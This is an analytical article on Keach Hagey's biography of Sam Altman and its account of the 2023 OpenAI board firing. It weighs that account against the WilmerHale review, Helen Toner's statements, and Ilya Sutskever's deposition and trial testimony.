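# Keach Hagey's "The Optimist" and its account of the OpenAI board crisis

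## The firing, the book and how Hagey reported it

*The Optimist: Sam Altman, OpenAI, and the Race to Invent the Future* is a biography of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Keach Hagey, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, wrote it, and W. W. Norton published it on 20 May 2025. Its best-known part covers November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman on a Friday and he had his job back by the following Wednesday. The directors gave the public little more than one sentence of explanation. Hagey tried to find out their reasons, and the Journal published her account of the firing ("the excerpt") on 28 March 2025, ahead of the book.

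### From dismissal to return

Four of OpenAI's six directors voted on Thursday 16 November 2023 to remove Altman. The next day, Altman was in Las Vegas for the Grand Prix. They told him on a video call around noon Pacific time, minutes before the decision took effect. Within half an hour, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four, broke the news to Greg Brockman, the company's president and board chairman.

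OpenAI (2023) announced that a "deliberative review process" had led the board to conclude that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The company said the board "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI", but gave no example of this lack of candor. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, immediately became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his position as chair but was to keep his job. He resigned within hours, as Fortune's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported that day, and three senior researchers then resigned too.

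Talks about Altman's return began almost immediately. In a later account, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #10*, Altman said that two directors telephoned him on Saturday morning and that he refused out of anger, then agreed on one condition: "Only if the whole board quits." He added that he wished he had gone about it differently. On Sunday he and Brockman negotiated at OpenAI's headquarters, with Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, mediating. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as chief executive. Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman a research team of their own.

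On Monday 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it, and publicly apologised for his part in removing Altman. The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again on 22 November. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, chaired a new board with the economist Lawrence Summers and one member of the old board, Adam D'Angelo. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct.

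### Why a nonprofit board could dismiss him

At an ordinary company, the chief executive answers to directors elected by the shareholders. OpenAI, by contrast, began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI able to do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise capital, and the nonprofit kept control of it. Microsoft held a minority stake in that arm but had no seat on the nonprofit's board. The directors' duty was to the mission, and they could put it ahead of the investors' returns.

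Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The three independent directors were D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None of the three held equity in OpenAI. Under bylaws dating from January 2016, a majority of the board could remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Sutskever's vote gave the independent directors that majority.

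Four votes would not have been a majority a year earlier, when the board had nine members. Three of them, the investors Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd, left during 2023, and the empty seats became a cause of friction. Hagey described "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board" to the podcast network TWiT. The network's written summary, *The Optimist's Gambit*, adds that Altman often turned down candidates and proposed friends.

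### Explanations before the book

The board's wording left people guessing why it had fired Altman. Transformer's *Book Review* lists some of the guesses: a plot by effective altruists (members of a philanthropic movement, many of whom worry about catastrophic risks from AI), something illegal that Altman had done, or a bid for power by Sutskever. Another popular guess was a dispute over AI safety. On the day Altman returned, news reports linked his dismissal to Q*, a secret OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning that had alarmed some staff. OpenAI's managers had already told employees that there had been no "malfeasance", and Shear had denied that the board fired Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Other early reports suggested distrust of Altman. Axios described growing discontent with him, and The Washington Post reported in December 2023 that complaints of abusive behaviour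 had reached the board.

The new board's special committee hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to investigate the affair. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the November statement accurately described the old board's decision and its reasons. They found that the decision came from a "loss of trust" between the board and Altman, not from worries about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. Taylor said the breakdown in trust also involved Brockman, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. The lawyers also faulted the old board for acting in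 haste, without notifying key stakeholders or conducting a full inquiry, and for giving Altman no chance to answer.

They concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The second finding means only that nothing obliged the directors to fire him. They could still have had good reason to. The review's client was also awkward, because it was a committee of the board that had taken over as part of the deal for Altman's return. The public received only the summary, which describes no specific incidents. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had released no written report. Altman told the magazine that the new directors had received oral briefings on the findings, but someone involved disputed even that.

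Toner gave the first long account by one of the four in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she rejected the theory that a technical breakthrough had frightened the directors. She said Altman had for years withheld information and misrepresented what was happening at the company, "in some cases outright lying to the board". He had a harmless-sounding explanation each time, she said, but all four eventually concluded that they could not believe him.

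Toner's most quoted example was that the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". It is weaker than her other examples because, as The Atlantic had reported, OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, so quietly that many employees failed to notice. She also said that Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board after she co-wrote an October 2023 paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic. She said the directors were already seriously discussing firing him at the time, so the quarrel over the paper cannot have started the process. Toner was defending a decision that had cost her a board seat, but her version and WilmerHale's agree on the main point, that trust had broken down. Before 2025, neither she nor the lawyers had publicly explained, step by step, how that happened.

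### Hagey and the earlier episodes

Hagey has spent most of her career covering media and technology companies and their owners. Her first book, *The King of Content* (2018), was about the media magnate Sumner Redstone. In spring 2023, before the crisis, she and her colleague Berber Jin published a profile of Altman in the Journal. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, that profile grew into the biography. She also shared the byline on one of the Journal's 2023 reconstructions of the firing.

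The book covers Altman's life up to then, including his childhood in St. Louis, his first start-up, his years at the start-up investor Y Combinator, the founding of OpenAI and his rivalry with Elon Musk. Two earlier episodes are relevant to his firing in November 2023. The first was at Loopt, a location-sharing service he started as a student at Stanford. Transformer quotes Hagey as writing that "much of the senior management" complained to Loopt's board that Altman "sometimes said things that weren't true", and that a dozen senior leaders later wanted him replaced as chief executive. Publishers Weekly's review of the book links his near-removal to a different complaint, an allegation that in 2009 he had helped former colleagues illegally reverse-engineer a competitor's code. Altman kept his job, and Loopt was sold "for parts" in 2012.

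The grievance at Y Combinator was milder. Jessica Livingston, one of its founders, was "surprised and hurt" to learn how much time Altman was giving to OpenAI, and reportedly did not speak to him for years. Another partner defended him to Hagey as a moral person who avoids conflict and communicates poorly, adding that "sometimes he moves so quickly that he breaks trust".

The Loopt story closely resembles the OpenAI one, because in both, senior staff bypassed Altman to tell the board that he was not truthful. The complainants were different people at a different company, so the OpenAI complaints are hard to attribute to a single office feud. The Y Combinator story is weaker evidence, because divided attention is common and has little to do with lying. Hindsight may also have affected both accounts. Anyone a biographer asked about Altman's honesty after November 2023 knew why the question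 was interesting, and a famous firing can make old irritations look like early signs of the same pattern.

### Interviews, access and unnamed sources

Norton's page for Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025) gives "more than two hundred interviews". The publisher's longer description, found in library catalogues, puts the number above 250 and lists family, friends, teachers, mentors, co-founders, colleagues and investors, as well as "hours with Altman himself". *OpenAI Saga Part 4*, a newsletter on the firing, repeats the higher figure and adds that Hagey pursued the main sources for more than a year. These totals cover Altman's whole life, so a reader cannot tell from them how many people spoke to her about the firing.

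Altman was reluctant to be profiled, and the Free Beacon quotes him objecting that a biography was "a decade or two premature" and would credit one man with the work of many. He still talked to Hagey. Before the book came out, he wrote on X that OpenAI had taken part in only two of the forthcoming books about it, Hagey's and one by the journalist Ashlee Vance. No book would get everything right, he wrote, "but these two authors are trying to". *OpenAI Saga Part 4* took a post by Altman as confirmation of the book's authenticity, but his remark that the two authors were trying to get everything right doesn't confirm any particular fact.

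OpenAI did not give every writer the same access. Karen Hao's critical history *Empire of AI* appeared on the same day as Hagey's book. In a Mashable interview reprinted in Creative Collaboration's *'Empire of AI' author on OpenAI's cult of AGI* (2025), Hao says OpenAI first agreed to cooperate, discussed terms for almost six months and then withdrew. She suspects that her direct emails to employees annoyed the company and that it had other authors to choose from. A writer in Hagey's position therefore risked losing access by antagonising OpenAI, at least until the interviews were over. But the excerpt accuses Altman of misleading his own board, which he would hardly have allowed if he had controlled the text. Even with access, Hagey did not always get clear answers. Publishers Weekly notes that Altman "mostly equivocated" when she asked whether OpenAI's turn to profit had brought about the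 arms race it was founded to avoid.

For the firing, Hagey relied heavily on people inside the events, many of them unnamed. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the excerpt as based on "insider accounts". In one passage that Transformer relays, Murati privately tells Toner how Altman gets his way with colleagues. The source may be one of the two women, both, or someone to whom one of them repeated the conversation, and these possibilities deserve different degrees of trust.

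Hagey's interviews help a little. She appeared on TWiT's Intelligent Machines, in the episode *The Optimist* (2025), dated 2 April 2025, and on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork two days later. The episode notes for Hard Fork's *Tech Stock Shock + Solving the Mystery of OpenAI's "Blip"* (2025) give lack of trust and poor communication as her explanation. According to the notes for the podcast Keen On America, she attributed the firing to tension between safety advocates and commercial interests, which is close to the theory that WilmerHale had ruled out. TWiT's summary includes both the struggle over board seats and particular occasions on which directors felt misled. It is labelled as AI-created and human-edited, and it gives the number of people who signed the staff letter as 770, which was the size of the entire staff. None of these texts is a transcript, so Hagey's quoted words are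 safer to rely on than anyone's paraphrase.

A reconstruction from interviews like these can be good on the sequence of events, such as who approached whom and when the directors met, because people from opposing camps remember such things and a reporter can compare their versions. It can also establish what the participants believed, or at least what they were prepared to say they had believed. It is much weaker on motive and the exact words of private conversations, and it cannot settle whether a false statement was a lie or the result of confusion when only two people were present and they disagree. Almost everyone involved had a reputation to protect, and Sutskever and Murati had each changed sides within days. The WilmerHale summary and Toner's interview were also public during much of Hagey's reporting, so some of the agreement among her sources may come from what they had read.

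Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker, praised Hagey's work in a 2026 interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, but said that even after it there "wasn't a definitive understanding of the actual alleged proof points". Firmer evidence on those points would have to come from documents written at the time, such as the memo on Altman's conduct that Sutskever sent to the independent directors in autumn 2023, and from sworn testimony, such as Sutskever's later deposition (recorded questioning by lawyers before a trial).

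## Hagey's account of why the board acted and why it failed

Hagey's account of the firing starts about a year earlier, with directors who found OpenAI hard to oversee. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a summary of the excerpt that misspells several names but keeps more detail than most, describes Toner and McCauley as frustrated that they lacked the technical knowledge to judge how risky the company's models were. They wanted an AI safety specialist on the board. The directors argued for a year over whom to choose, and Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked candidates, including Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Without a specialist, the independent directors relied heavily on what Altman told them.

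### What the directors found out for themselves

OpenAI and Microsoft's joint deployment safety board reviewed models before release. In winter 2022, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors that this body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which was not yet public. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that only one had been approved. This is the clearest alleged false statement to the whole board in Hagey's account, but Toner could not tell from the documents whether Altman knew that two approvals were missing or wrongly assumed that the reviews had finished.

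At around the same time, Microsoft began testing the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the deployment safety board's approval. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, says the test was of Sydney, an early version of the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing. TBPN Digest reports that OpenAI's directors then met for six hours and that neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned the test. One independent director heard about it only after the meeting, from an employee, as Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* also reports. Microsoft broke the procedure, and the complaint against Altman is that he did not tell the board, which assumes that he knew of the test when the directors met. Mowshowitz goes further and writes that Altman allowed the test.

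Hagey also mentions that OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling the board, which Toner had already made public. The OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund OpenAI had announced in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, mattered more. The directors assumed the company owned it. In summer 2023, one of them overheard someone at a dinner party say that OpenAI's investors were not getting the fund's profits. The directors spent months asking questions before they learned that Altman personally owned the fund, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* values at $175 million.

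TBPN Digest reports that OpenAI's executives first called the arrangement a temporary tax measure and then said it had simply been the faster way to set up the fund. Altman replied that he did not benefit from it, since he earned no management fees and no carried interest, the share of profits that a fund's manager normally keeps. If so, he can be accused of concealing the arrangement but not of profiting from it. Toner later objected that he had presented himself to the board as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI, and TWiT's summary of its interview with Hagey adds that he had told Congress much the same. Those statements may have been literally true, since owning the fund gave him no shares in OpenAI, but they left out something that directors judging his independence would have wanted to know.

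### What Sutskever and Murati brought

The directors' own discoveries had made them wary of Altman, but in Hagey's account it took two of his senior colleagues to turn that wariness into a case for dismissal. Al-Sibai reports in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Sutskever telephoned Toner, which he rarely did, not long after the directors learned who owned the fund. He suggested that she talk to Murati but did not tell her what he himself thought of Altman.

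Murati told Toner that Altman's management had caused years of dysfunction. One of her main examples was Brockman, who formally reported to her but went over her head to Altman whenever they disagreed. Altman did not deal with the conflict. According to the book, as quoted by Transformer, she also described how Altman first told people whatever would win them over and, if that failed, set out to "undermine you or destroy your credibility".

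When Murati raised these problems with Altman, he began bringing OpenAI's head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings, and did so for weeks. Large companies commonly include a third person in tense meetings, so the seriousness of the allegation depends on how the arrangement ended, and the retellings differ slightly on that. Al-Sibai writes that Altman insisted on it until Murati promised not to share certain information with the board. In TBPN Digest's version, he stopped once she made clear that she did not intend to share it. The first account sounds like pressure to withhold information from the board, while the second could mean that Altman had misjudged her plans.

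After Toner heard from Murati, Sutskever told Toner that he had lost trust in Altman, partly because Altman set senior employees against one another. His example, as Mowshowitz summarises it, involved Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher who later resigned in protest at the firing. Altman had promised both Sutskever and Pachocki that they could direct the company's research, and the confusion wasted months of work. Sutskever then began looking for a way to replace Altman. He also accused Brockman of "bullying", and Hagey writes that he "was terrified" that Altman would learn of their contacts with the board.

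Sutskever gathered dozens of examples of Altman's alleged lies and other toxic behaviour, many of them supported by screenshots from Murati's Slack account. He sent the material to the independent directors as PDFs in self-deleting Gmail messages. The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts* reports that Sutskever prepared two long documents on Altman's alleged misconduct. According to Al-Sibai, the independent directors told Sutskever they had worried that he was a spy testing their loyalty to Altman.

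The four directors discussed the evidence on confidential video calls before they voted. They also removed Brockman from the board because of what Murati had said about him.

Transformer concludes from the book that Murati and Sutskever instigated the firing, although many people had assumed the independent directors did. That is accurate for Sutskever, who made the first call, but less so for Murati. In Hagey's account, she gave Toner a damning account only after Sutskever had sent Toner to her, and Hagey does not report that she proposed dismissing anyone. The executives also did not create the directors' distrust, since Toner had caught the discrepancy over GPT-4 months before either of them spoke to her.

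### The lawyer and the absent colleague

In two of the allegations, Altman is supposed to have told a colleague that another person had said something, and that other person denied saying it.

GPT-4 Turbo was a newer version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Altman told Murati on Slack that the company's legal department had said the model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. She checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, who denied saying so. The directors received a screenshot of Altman's message, along with other evidence.

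If the screenshot is genuine, it records what Altman claimed. What the lawyer had told him is less certain, because Altman could have taken a vague or casual remark as clearance. Skipping the review might even have been defensible. Mowshowitz, who sides with the board, calls that choice "not crazy" and objects instead to the alleged lie about the lawyer's opinion. Accounts also differ on whom Altman misinformed. The Decoder reports that it was the board, during the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, but in the more detailed retellings it was Murati, and the directors learned of it from her evidence.

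The second allegation concerns the board's membership. Toner's October 2023 paper had praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot Claude, and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release had seemed to provoke. Altman confronted her about it. He then met other directors one by one to try to replace her, according to an earlier article in The Decoder. In Hagey's account, he told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board because of the paper, but McCauley had not said this. Mowshowitz reports that Hagey calls Altman's claim the most egregious of the alleged lies.

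A claim like this can only work if the directors do not check it with each other. Sutskever would have been more willing to give up on Toner if he believed that McCauley, who often agreed with her, had already done so. Removing Altman took four votes, so if he had replaced Toner with an ally, the other three directors who voted against him in November would have been one vote short.

The evidence comes from two people who both voted to fire Altman. Sutskever described what Altman told him, and McCauley described what she had or had not said. McCauley might have criticised the paper in milder terms, which Altman then exaggerated or misunderstood. In that case he would not have made the story up, but it would still have been a serious error for a chief executive to make while trying to remove one of the people who supervised him.

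### How the incidents add up

Hagey considers Altman's actions concerning but thinks none of them individually warranted firing him, according to the notes to her Hard Fork interview. According to the notes to her first interview on Keen On America, the directors believed they had seen "a pattern of deliberate deception".

The public phrase "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" suits that kind of case. Only two of the incidents, those about the GPT-4 approvals and McCauley, involve an alleged false statement to directors. In the incidents involving India, the launch of ChatGPT and the Startup Fund, the complaint is that Altman stayed silent. The phrase covers both, since a person can fail to be candid without lying. It does not cover the GPT-4 Turbo message or Murati's complaints about his management, which concerned his treatment of staff. Those mattered to the directors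 because they suggested that people who worked with Altman every day also had trouble believing him.

Every incident has a possible innocent explanation, so how convincing the pattern is depends on how independent the incidents are. Toner found the missing approvals in paperwork, an employee mentioned the India test by chance, and another director overheard the remark about the fund. These discoveries did not come from a single hostile source, so it is harder to attribute them all to bad luck. The later evidence is less independent because Sutskever and Murati chose what to collect, both had grievances against Altman, and Sutskever already wanted him out. By then the directors also had reason to assume the worst about any new incident.

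Altman has mostly answered in general terms. After his return he wrote on X that there had been "real misunderstandings" between him and the board. PC Gamer reported that when The Verge asked what they were, he declined to explain and pointed to the independent review. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, had told employees the day after the firing that it was "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board", according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. In a tense call after the firing, the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception. He repeatedly said "This is just so fucked up", according to people on the call cited in a New Yorker passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. None of these responses addresses the McCauley story or the missing approvals. Altman did give a specific answer about the Startup Fund, denying that he profited from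 it, but that does not explain why the directors had to find out for themselves.

### Peter Thiel's warning and the dispute over safety

The excerpt opens at a private dinner in Los Angeles shortly before the crisis. The investor Peter Thiel, an early backer of OpenAI, warned Altman about effective altruists inside the company. He blamed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and whose work Thiel had once funded. The Decoder quotes Thiel as saying that "Eliezer has programmed half the people in your company" to believe in "that stuff". Altman was not worried. He pointed out that Elon Musk, who shared such fears about AI, had left OpenAI in 2018. Hagey then turns to the directors' secret video meetings.

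Readers have interpreted this opening in opposite ways. The Decoder concluded that the excerpt supported earlier reports that AI safety was central to the firing. Mowshowitz concluded that the firing had nothing to do with Thiel's warning and complained that the scene would mislead anyone who did not read on. The details of the account favour Mowshowitz on the directors' motive. In the incidents it describes, they object that Altman gave them wrong or incomplete information, never that a model is too dangerous or that OpenAI is moving too fast. In December 2023, Toner likewise told The Wall Street Journal that the issue was a lack of trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). She said the aim had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission".

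Much of the disputed information was still about safety. The enhancements, the India test and GPT-4 Turbo all involved the deployment safety board. The fight over board seats was partly about adding a safety specialist, and Toner's paper was about how AI companies signal that they take safety seriously. A board that cared less about safety might never have asked for the GPT-4 paperwork. So it is reasonable to say that concern about safety led the directors to check on Altman, and that what they found led them to fire him. The dinner scene is better evidence of what Altman's circle feared than of what the directors were planning.

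### Why the directors lost

The directors came to depend on Murati for both their case against Altman and their plan to replace him. They expected her to keep employees calm as interim chief executive while they looked for a permanent one. But she had also supplied some of their most detailed evidence, and they felt they could not reveal that. According to Hagey, their public statement was short because they could not describe the strongest incidents without exposing her.

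The directors also said little inside the company, so staff had to guess at their reasons. Platformer reported that some employees took a remark about building AI that benefits "all of humanity" as a hint that the directors thought OpenAI was moving too quickly. Many of Altman's supporters came to see the firing as a coup.

According to Mowshowitz's summary, the directors did not tell Murati why they had fired Altman when they asked her to take over. He points out that protecting their source does not explain this, since the source was Murati herself. She knew what she had told Toner, but she may not have known how much it had influenced the directors or what else they had found, and they were asking her to defend their decision.

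At one meeting, Murati and other executives told the directors that the whole executive team would quit unless the directors explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes. To explain it, the directors would have had to use Murati's evidence in front of her colleagues, while she was among those demanding an answer, and they did not. In a passage from the excerpt quoted by the blogger Reece (2025), Hagey writes that instead of calming employees, Murati "was leading her colleagues in a revolt against the board".

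The revolt was easier to lead because nearly 800 employees stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. "The employees were looking at millions of dollars each," Hagey told TWiT. She thinks they believed their shares would be worthless without Altman, because he was the one who dealt with investors. Microsoft then offered jobs to anyone who left, which made the threat to resign believable. The directors also faced pressure, and Toner accused OpenAI of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her bring Altman back.

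Hagey also commented on OpenAI's structure in her second Keen On America interview, in May 2025, saying that investors had "helplessly sat on the sidelines" while Microsoft could do little except cajole and offer Altman a job. That was true of their legal position, but in practice the job offer gave Microsoft strong leverage. OpenAI's value lay largely in its employees, and the nonprofit's directors could not make them stay and work for Altman's successor.

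The Decoder reports that Sutskever expected employees to welcome Altman's removal and was surprised when they backed him. Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter demanding that the board resign. According to the Hard Fork notes, they switched sides because they were worried about the company's stability. The two had given the directors much of their evidence, so once they publicly asked for Altman back, the independent directors had nobody inside OpenAI to vouch for that evidence.

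Some of this was known before the excerpt appeared. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Murati and Sutskever were major sources of the board's information, which Murati strongly denied, and Toner said two months later that two executives had come forward with screenshots. Hagey added what the complaints contained, how the two executives had gathered their evidence, and how much the directors had counted on Murati's support. The Decoder noted that this contradicted Murati's claim that she had not been involved in the removal. A later statement from Murati, read on air by the online news show TYT (2026), is closer to Hagey's version. Murati said that the board "sought feedback" and that "everything I shared was accurate". She presents herself as having answered the directors' questions, which leaves open whether she knew or wanted what they would do with her answers.

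## What testimony, documents and other reporting show

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI let lawyers question under oath most of the people in Hagey's account. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's mission to enrich themselves. Altman's firing was a side issue, but a magistrate judge ruled it relevant. Lawyers used it to attack both Altman's honesty, on Musk's side, and the directors' judgement, on OpenAI's.

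### Sutskever reads the excerpt

At his deposition in San Francisco on 1 October 2025, the lawyers handed Sutskever the excerpt as an exhibit. He did not know the article, and he said he had not spoken to Hagey for it and did not know who had. Yet the excerpt describes what he was thinking in 2023, so Hagey must have relied on other people or documents for that.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, read Sutskever two of the book's sentences about his thinking. In one, Hagey writes that he had been waiting for a moment when the board's dynamics would allow for Altman's replacement. Sutskever confirmed this, saying he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam" and that a run of quick departures had produced one. He could not remember who had left, but Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd all left in 2023. In the other sentence, Hagey writes that he was "astounded" by the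 staff's reaction because he had expected them to cheer. Sutskever denied expecting cheers and said he had thought employees would not "feel strongly either way".

Hagey was right about his intentions but overstated his expectations. The error doesn't change the story much, since he misjudged the staff in both versions, but it suggests some caution about her other descriptions of people's private thoughts. His correction also makes his confirmation of the first sentence more convincing, because he was evidently not agreeing to whatever Eddy read out.

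Eddy then asked how long Sutskever had been planning to propose Altman's removal. Sutskever said "planning" was the wrong word because it had not been feasible, but he had been considering it for "at least a year". After he repeated this at the trial, Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had spent the year collecting evidence, although the same article also says he had spent it considering the removal. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports only that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. The deposition supports Bloomberg's version, because Sutskever said he collected the screenshots after the independent directors asked for them, and they asked only after he had started discussing Altman with them, which Hagey dates to autumn 2023.

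### The memo and where its evidence came from

Sutskever testified that the directors had already heard his complaints before he wrote the memo and wanted something to back them up. He thought D'Angelo had most likely requested it, by asking whether Sutskever had screenshots, though the three independent directors might have asked together. Retellings of Hagey's account leave the impression that Sutskever assembled a file and brought it to the board on his own initiative.

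Sutskever charged at the start of the 52-page memo that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying", undermines his executives and sets them against one another. He confirmed that this was his view at the time. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered "Termination". He had kept the memo from Altman because he felt that Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear". He used disappearing email because he feared a leak. He had also written a separate memo criticising Brockman. All of this agrees with Hagey's account.

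Eddy's questions showed that Sutskever had relied on what Murati told him without checking it with the people concerned, a weakness that retellings of the excerpt had barely mentioned. Most of the screenshots, perhaps all, came from her. Sutskever thought that even a text exchange between Altman and Brockman had reached him through her. He "fully believed" what she told him. Asked why he had not checked, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

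Sutskever wrote in the memo that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Hagey's own reporting on Y Combinator is milder and draws on people who were there. Sutskever also wrote that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, again relying on Murati and without asking Brockman. He did not speak to Diane Yoon either, the human resources executive who sat in on Murati's meetings with Altman and could have helped settle whether Altman brought her along to put pressure on Murati.

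The most serious gap concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had titled that section of the memo "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", referring to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer, and the deployment safety board. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board's review. He now realised that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a review either. Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view. Sutskever said he had not, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

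That admission concerns how he knew and does not refute the accusation. He also defended second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation", and the memo suggested people for the directors to talk to, including the research executive Bob McGrew. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed those suggestions. He called the whole process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

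Sutskever based some of the memo on his own experience. He said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever called that lying, though a chief executive who can't bear to disappoint anyone might do the same. Another complaint was about indecision. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting this.

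Sutskever had little to gain from criticising Altman. Reuters reports that Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Musk was demanding enormous damages and Altman's removal, so standing by the memo's main charge could only hurt the company.

### Toner's seat and the talks with Anthropic

Sutskever called Toner's October 2023 paper "a strange thing for her to do" as a director and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He had discussed her departure from the board with Altman and had supported it "at least at one point".

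This complicates the allegation that Altman falsely quoted McCauley as wanting Toner gone. If Sutskever already disliked the paper, Altman had less need to invent McCauley's support. But Sutskever may have supported Toner's removal because he believed the claim about McCauley, and he told Eddy that he did not remember the specifics of his conversation with Altman. The story came up again in Toner's trial testimony, according to Field and Lopatto's (2026) live courtroom notes in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Toner could confirm that she had heard it, but she was not in the room when Altman spoke to Sutskever.

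He also said that he had not often spoken to Toner or McCauley before autumn 2023, which makes a long-running plot between him and the independent directors less likely.

Eddy also had Sutskever confirm that Holden Karnofsky, whom he associated with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, Dario's sister. Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy too. Eddy then asked about a proposal to merge the two companies, under which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever said that Toner told the other directors about it on a call on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing, and that he did not know which side had made the first approach. On a second call, Dario and Daniela Amodei were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but he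 remembered the other directors as far more open to it and Toner as the most supportive.

Toner disputed his version after the transcript became public. But at the trial she agreed that the board had discussed both a merger and making Dario Amodei chief executive. Field and Lopatto quote her as calling it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

According to this testimony, the talks began after the vote and lasted a very short time, so they are poor evidence of a motive for the firing and look more like improvisation. They fit Hagey's account, in which the directors had counted on Murati to hold the company together and had little to fall back on when she did not.

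Sutskever also described a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that point his answer was "definitely 'No'". This helps explain why he changed sides. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that he testified at the trial that he signed the letter supporting Altman to try to save the company from destruction. In the deposition he denied having worried about his own equity.

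### The trial in Oakland

The trial ran for three weeks in April and May 2026. Murati, Toner and McCauley testified by recorded video deposition, while Sutskever and Altman testified in person.

Murati gave the first-hand evidence on GPT-4 Turbo that Sutskever could not. She testified under oath that Altman's claim to her about the legal department was false, according to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. She had checked with Kwon, and Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her as saying that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". Her careful wording leaves open the possibility that Kwon had been vaguer with Altman than he was with her.

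Murati was much less helpful to the directors on the firing itself. She said that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she had wanted Altman back. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) also quotes her complaint that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent. If Hagey is right, the directors had said so little partly to protect Murati.

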